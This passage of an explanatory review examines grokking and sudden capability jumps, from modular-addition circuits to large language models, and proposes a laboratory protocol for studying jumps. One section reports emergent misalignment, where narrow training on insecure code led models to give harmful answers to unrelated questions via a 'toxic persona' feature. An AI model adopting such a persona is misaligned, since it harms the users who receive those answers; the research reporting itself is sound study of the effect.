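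They then varied how much the attention could depend on the input. Most networks used the pizza algorithm below a certain level and the clock algorithm above it. Wider networks switched at a higher level. These results cover only networks that arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, about 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the others mostly unexplained.

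Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks, the inputs to such a group formed a flat disc, as they did in a pizza network. The two designs were also nearly indistinguishable across hundreds of new networks.

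A design that received the two numbers side by side, instead of adding or averaging them first, produced a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the torus and the disc in the same family because the disc is a projection of the torus, much as a shadow is a projection of an object.

The original evidence for a difference came instead from the networks' final scores. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their pizza example and 0.85 for their clock example, on a scale where 0 means that the distance between the two numbers completely determines the right answer's score. Two networks can therefore look alike in one layer and behave differently at the output, so anyone who claims they share an algorithm should specify the level of description.

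### A common algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a description abstract enough to cover the clock, the pizza and networks without attention. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. The right answer is the one that belongs to every group's set.

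The paper also proves that a network needs few frequencies. For a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, as this result suggests.

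The evidence covers networks with one to four layers, trained on many different moduli and with many different settings. In most of these networks, the researchers could replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The abstract algorithm leaves out which frequencies a network uses and how its parts combine them, because these details vary between networks.

It is less clear whether the sameness extends beyond addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that a single algorithm covers all group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations or rearrangements. They also found that the particular components and the order in which they developed varied between runs. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on rearrangements and found circuits that didn't fit that algorithm. These circuits sort rearrangements into subsets called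 cosets. The combined account by Wu and colleagues (Step 2) reconciles some of these findings. The common-algorithm paper conjectures that approximate cosets will turn up in networks trained on any group, but its experiments are all on modular addition.

Something similar happens in language models. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits for several tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The attention heads filling a given role changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and it often appeared in models of other sizes too. For these tasks, an explanation can leave out which head fills each role.

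Grokking doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. Also in 2024, Neil Mallinar and colleagues taught modular arithmetic to kernel machines, which answer a question by combining the answers to similar training examples. After each round, the researchers adjusted the measure of similarity to emphasise the features that had most affected the predictions. The machines fitted their training data perfectly from the start, yet accuracy on unseen sums went from near zero to perfect within a few rounds. Over those rounds, the machines gradually learned features with the same repeating structure as those in neural networks.

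### The same circuit or the same jump

Most of these comparisons are between finished networks, so they are better evidence that the same mechanism forms than that the same jump occurs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their networks on 90 per cent of the sums, and with that much data there is usually little delay before a network generalises. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes networks trained on every possible pair, so there were no unseen pairs to generalise to.

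Researchers could compare jumps the way Guggenheim compared fluids. They would divide the time in each run by the length of its plateau and the circuit's strength by its final value, then check whether the curves from different architectures coincide. "Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation" reports that its five networks passed through nearly the same states at different speeds, which is encouraging. If the curves do coincide, researchers would still need to explain why.

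### Why networks might end up alike

Such different learners may represent numbers as waves partly because the task is symmetric. If you add 1 to either number, you add 1 to the answer, so the addition table keeps its form when you shift the numbers round the circle. A wave also keeps its form when you shift it, because only its peaks move. The reduction to 19 directions in Step 4 also comes from symmetry.

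But all frequencies are equivalent under the symmetry, so symmetry can't explain why a network uses five of them rather than all 56. It also doesn't explain the memorising solution, which the network learns first on the same task. Symmetry may fail there because the full table is symmetric but a random 30 per cent of it is not.

Margin maximisation is another candidate explanation. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Ordinary training often increases it. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that a solution using every frequency has the largest possible margin in a simple one-layer network. If training from any seed leads towards the largest margin, different seeds should give similar solutions.

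However, networks with more layers or a learned embedding use only a few frequencies, and the paper leaves the reason open. A proof about the best final solution also doesn't explain why accuracy jumps during training.

A preference for small weights can explain only some cases of grokking. In Varma and colleagues' account, it explains why a network changes after it has fitted its training data. But Kumar and colleagues' network grokked while its weights grew, and the kernel machines had no gradually trained weights for weight decay to shrink.

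A neuron's starting weights may also not matter because the network has so many neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* includes an example with 1,024 neurons and a task equivalent to addition modulo 15. Nearly equal numbers of neurons settled on each of the seven possible frequencies, with their peaks in random positions. What any one neuron does presumably depends on chance, but with so many neurons the totals hardly vary. This explanation does not apply to networks that use a few frequencies, because the choice of frequencies then differs from seed to seed.

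### What the renormalization group has and these explanations lack

Physicists can use the renormalization group to show why most differences between magnets and fluids stop mattering. Anyone can check in advance whether a system has the few features that still matter, and experimenters can measure the exponent the theory predicts.

Margin maximisation comes closest to this. Training leads many different starting points towards similar solutions, much as the block procedure leads many different magnets towards one fixed point. But the block procedure relates one system to another, while training changes a single network over time, so an argument about training could explain why the random seed doesn't matter, but not why the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and the kernel machine should behave alike.

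To explain that, a theorist would need to reduce each design to a simpler description and prove that all the designs lead to the same one. The theory should also predict something measurable about the jump, such as how steeply the delay grows as the training set shrinks towards the smallest size that allows generalisation. If that steepness were the same across architectures but different for tasks with another symmetry, the comparison with universality in physics would be much stronger.

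### Networks with no simple description

The search for coarse variables may fail because none exist. Freeborn argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that networks by default learn a patchwork of separate solutions to different parts of their task. Large networks can easily fit data this way, and small adjustments to the weights tend to produce local fixes before general rules. Once the network gets the training answers right, the loss puts little pressure on it to reorganise.

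On this view, a unified solution usually needs a pressure towards simplicity and a task with a simple rule to discover. Modular addition with weight decay has both. Freeborn contrasts it with arithmetic in large language models, which Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues describe as a "bag of heuristics". For instance, some neurons respond when a number falls within a certain range.

Freeborn overstates the role of weight decay by claiming that a network without it never stops memorising. Kumar and colleagues' network is one counterexample, and Clauw and colleagues also got networks to grok without weight decay by holding the total size of the weights constant. The more general claim, that unity needs some favourable condition, is consistent with these cases. Freeborn (2026) also says in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that what networks learn often doesn't match the task's natural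 variables, so researchers could overlook a good coarse variable because they have no name for it.

Even an ability that is a patchwork of hundreds of small rules can have a coarse description, because the number of rules learned might predict accuracy well, whichever rules they are. We would expect such an ability to improve gradually, unless the task needs nearly all the rules at once. If the ability jumped on a task that doesn't, the explanation would have to identify what made so many separate rules form together.

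## Applying the six requirements to jumps in large language models

Most of the experiments in the six steps used networks small enough to retrain many times. Reported jumps in large language models are usually one of four kinds: a benchmark score that improves long after the model has fitted the relevant text, sudden success during reinforcement learning, a sudden shift to harmful answers during further training on a narrow task, or a jump in score from one released model to the next. The table shows how much evidence there is for each requirement.

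| Requirement | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Harmful answers | Between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specified jump | Partial | Good | Good for two open models | None |
| 2. Mechanism | Correlations only | None | Partial | None |
| 3. Causal link | None | None | Partial | None |
| 4. Suddenness | None | Plausible but untested | None | None |
| 5. Timing | A pattern in one run | Experiments, no formula | Experiments, no formula | None |
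| 6. Irrelevant details | None | Little | Little | None |

### Delayed generalisation during pretraining

During pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the model usually sees each passage about once. Grokking networks see the same examples thousands of times, so it isn't obvious that anything like grokking should happen in pretraining. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for it in ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the single training run of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them.

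They took 10,000 training passages and 10,000 test questions in each of four areas, including maths and code. A passage counted as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They trained each checkpoint a little on following instructions so it could answer the questions. Then they grouped the passages by when the model memorised them, grouped the questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and matched passages to similar questions. In the matched groups they plotted, accuracy rose well after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later.

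These curves make the jump look more certain than it is. If you select questions because the model answers them correctly from a certain checkpoint onwards, their accuracy has to reach 100 per cent at that checkpoint, however gradually the model improves overall. The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart. A useful control would be to match passages with questions at random and see whether the delays change.

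To look for a mechanism, Li and colleagues examined each passage's pathway, the list of experts it mainly uses in each layer. After memorisation, the pathways of different passages became more alike, and each pathway became smoother from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with test accuracy (absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), while training loss had no consistent relationship with it.

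The correlations cover only the checkpoints after accuracy began its sustained rise. Several of the rank correlations have exactly the values that four, five or six checkpoints with one tie would produce, so each probably rests on about that many points. Any two quantities that drift steadily over five checkpoints will correlate strongly. Pathways were also very similar at the start of pretraining, when the model could do very little, so similarity alone can't determine accuracy.

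Li and colleagues also prove that simpler routing gives a better guarantee on test error in a one-layer model. But the proof assumes the lazy regime from Step 4, in which internal representations stay fixed, so it can't explain why or when the routing changes. It would be more informative to copy the part of each layer that chooses the experts from a later OLMoE checkpoint into an earlier one and see whether accuracy improves. That part is small, and anyone could run this test.

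### Sudden success in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used this method to teach Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to solve puzzles based on the computer game Manufactoria. The solution to each puzzle is a small program, in a language the researchers invented, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the main family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern. The researchers used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before this training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

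When the reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, the model learned nothing, because every attempt received the same reward. The researchers then tried starting with a warm-up that rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The rate of full solutions was still below 1 per cent when they switched to the pass/fail reward, and it stayed there for about 450 steps before rising abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

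This is a well-specified jump, and its suddenness may have a simple explanation. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes per step |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 8 |
| 10% | 77 |

At the first of these rates, the model would have one success to learn from about every 13 steps. Each success makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up much as it does in the product model of Step 4. Sun and colleagues also attribute the plateau mainly to scarce rewards, but they describe the jump as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. To test whether the model discovers the strategy then or already uses it occasionally, someone could make perhaps 100,000 attempts with each of several checkpoints from the plateau. If the success rate climbs smoothly from a very low level,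 training was amplifying a strategy the model already had, whereas if the rate stays flat and then leaps, something new probably formed.

The same uncertainty affects the claim that the model could not solve these puzzles before training. It failed all 12,800 attempts, but its average success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02 per cent. The result therefore doesn't rule out the argument, made by some researchers, that reinforcement learning only makes existing skills more reliable.

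The evidence on timing is better because the researchers changed the training and saw the timing of the jump change. Reusing earlier successful attempts made the jump start sooner but made the rise slower. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the jump start sooner but made training less stable. When the researchers replaced the warm-up with practice on other puzzles, matching more complicated patterns led to near-complete success, but equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a full solution, even with the warm-up.

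These experiments identify several causes of the jump but do not describe anything inside the model. A model with 4 billion weights is small enough for many laboratories to study, so this may be the most promising of the four cases for finding a mechanism.

### A sudden turn to harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This is a change in behaviour rather than a new ability, but the same six requirements apply.

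Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, then tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, for about 40 steps. They asked both copies to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by a friend, and had another model score the answers. The copy trained on insecure code gave significantly worse answers than the other copy on both seeds for only two of the 12 models, which have 235 and 671 billion weights. It did so on one seed for three others.

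In the largest model, the difference between the copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task, so the change came late when measured by progress on the task, though early when measured by training steps. For the other model, the last checkpoint without a significant difference was step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. These step numbers depend partly on the length of the test, because a longer test would detect a small difference sooner.

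Miles Wang and others found a candidate mechanism in internal features resembling a "toxic persona", and could control the misbehaviour by changing them (cited in Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *An Emergent Mirage*). A method cited by Schreiber and Goldstein interferes with such features during training, and it reduced misalignment about tenfold in two models. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing that a mechanism's formation caused the change, though the result doesn't explain why the change is abrupt.

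Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal transition in a simpler version of the experiment. They froze the model's original weights and trained only a tiny add-on, called an adapter, and its direction turned suddenly during training. Rao and colleagues repeated this with a 14-billion-weight model and financial advice, alternating between harmful and safe examples. To detect a turn, they compared the adapter at each step with its state five steps before and five steps after. They found a spike near step 200 in the first round of training but not in later rounds, and the spike didn't match the rise in harmful answers. But the scores they cite for this comparison seem to come from a larger adapter, which makes the mismatch less convincing.

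The researchers also found that 40 safe examples at first seemed to cure the model, and further harmful training did not bring the misbehaviour back. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make the model misbehave again. Without this check, an explanation of the model's apparent resistance would really have described an effect of answer length.

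The abrupt change in harmful answers may also be only a small part of what training does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch, who used order parameters to divide the change in a model's output into parts such as style and persona. Alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total and deteriorated last. Some of the outcome also seems to depend on the model's state before the narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity on a set of questions to predict which of them would get worse answers after training. A full account would therefore need to describe both the starting model and how training changes it.

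### A leap between releases

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games with no instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best score for a leading AI model was 0.5 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

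The first problem is that the scoring would make steady improvement in efficiency look like a long stretch near zero followed by a steep rise. To score a model on each level, the Foundation divides the human number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs four times as many moves as a person scores about 6 per cent, one that needs twice as many scores 25 per cent, and one that matches the person scores 100 per cent. The Foundation also stops a model that uses more than five times the typical human number of moves.

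The test setup matters even more. The software around a model, called a harness, controls what the model can remember between moves. The standard harness lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write, while OpenAI's also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version of Astra with both harnesses and different amounts of reasoning:

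| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

So the same model can score from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. At launch, too, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built, although the same harness made no difference on another game.

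The harness doesn't explain everything, since scores with the standard setup still rose from under 1 to 70.3 per cent. But the lowest- and highest-scoring models differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The training data probably changed too, and may have included similar puzzles. The Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour codes for an earlier ARC benchmark without being told them. Some scores also fell between the two extremes. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5, and 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness.

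ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in capability, which may be a fair description of what users can now do. But the data, model, training and test setup all changed, so nobody has specified a single transition to explain. A developer could specify one by running many checkpoints from one training run on the same games, with the same harness and reasoning effort. The developer should plot scores for each game separately. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so scores on individual games might jump even if the average rises smoothly.

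### Why large models are harder to explain

The most basic obstacle is that developers usually train a large model only once, which rules out the comparison of seeds in Step 1.

There are also too few checkpoints, and they often start too late. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the open OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the first comes after 4 billion tokens. Published estimates put the formation of induction heads between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, so this jump, the best understood in language models, probably happens before the first checkpoint. For a closed model, outside researchers may have no checkpoints at all. Schreiber and Goldstein could not find out when GPT-4o changed and could show only that a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

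Descriptions of what happens inside large models are also long and incomplete. A pathway in OLMoE shows which experts processed a passage but not what they computed. Even for simple copying in much smaller models, Baherwani and colleagues' transplants (Step 3) involved 16 attention heads.

Small models don't always show the jump. In the insecure-code experiment, no open model below 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both seeds. Such jumps have to be studied in large models, although 40 steps of narrow training is short enough to repeat.

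### What a laboratory should do when it sees a jump

1. Check that the ability is new. Run the models from before and after the jump with the same prompts, harness and reasoning effort, and try several setups. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) shows why. Changing 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights raised its maths score from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, but the unedited model already scored 44 to 52 per cent with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The edit had mostly stopped it from repeating itself until it ran out of space.

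2. Save enough to restart training. This means the weights, the optimiser's internal state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. Early checkpoints should be close together. Aoyama and colleagues saved one every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. If a laboratory continued this pattern to a trillion tokens, it would need only 57 checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a 7-billion-weight model would take up about 800 gigabytes in total. The pattern leaves large gaps late in training, so the laboratory should also keep recent checkpoints temporarily and save them permanently if a score starts to rise.

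3. Watch for changes nobody thought to test. The method of Arnold and colleagues from Step 1 does this, but some of their sharpest peaks came from a single odd checkpoint, after which the outputs returned almost to normal. Comparing the checkpoints on either side of a peak exposes these false alarms.

4. Repeat only the part of training that contains the jump. Restart from the last checkpoint before it, save very frequently, and run several copies with the data in different orders. If the jump fits within 1,000 steps of a 500,000-step run, ten copies cost 2 per cent of the original training. This is the forking test from Step 5, and it should come before the other timing tests because it gives them a baseline.

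5. Look for the same jump in the smallest model that has it. Train at least ten seeds, then change one thing at a time, such as the amount of relevant data, the batch size or the reward. If no small model shows the jump, repeat the narrow training or reinforcement learning on the large one.

6. Try a transplant between the checkpoints on either side of the jump. Start with large blocks, such as the attention weights in a quarter of the layers, and narrow down from any block that restores the ability. Test on prompts that played no part in choosing the block. As a control, transplant the same block between two checkpoints from the plateau. If no single block works, try pairs, because the ability may need parts from several places. Where training changed only an adapter, the adapter contains everything that changed, so the search is much smaller.

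7. Make the candidate mechanism form earlier or later, by reweighting the training examples or clamping the relevant parts as in Step 3. The mechanism and the ability should move together, and unrelated abilities should not move with them.

The laboratory should publish what it finds even if it gets no further than the fourth or fifth of these. The report should go through the six requirements one by one, give the evidence for each, and say whether it comes from a correlation or an intervention. It should also give the number of runs, including failed ones, and list the transplants that had no effect. For the Manufactoria puzzles, an honest summary might read:

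The rate of full solutions rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent after about 450 training steps with pass/fail reward. Without a warm-up, it did not rise. Reusing successful attempts made it rise sooner. Scarce rewards may explain the plateau before the rise, but testing this requires measuring the success rate more precisely. Nobody yet knows what changed inside the model.
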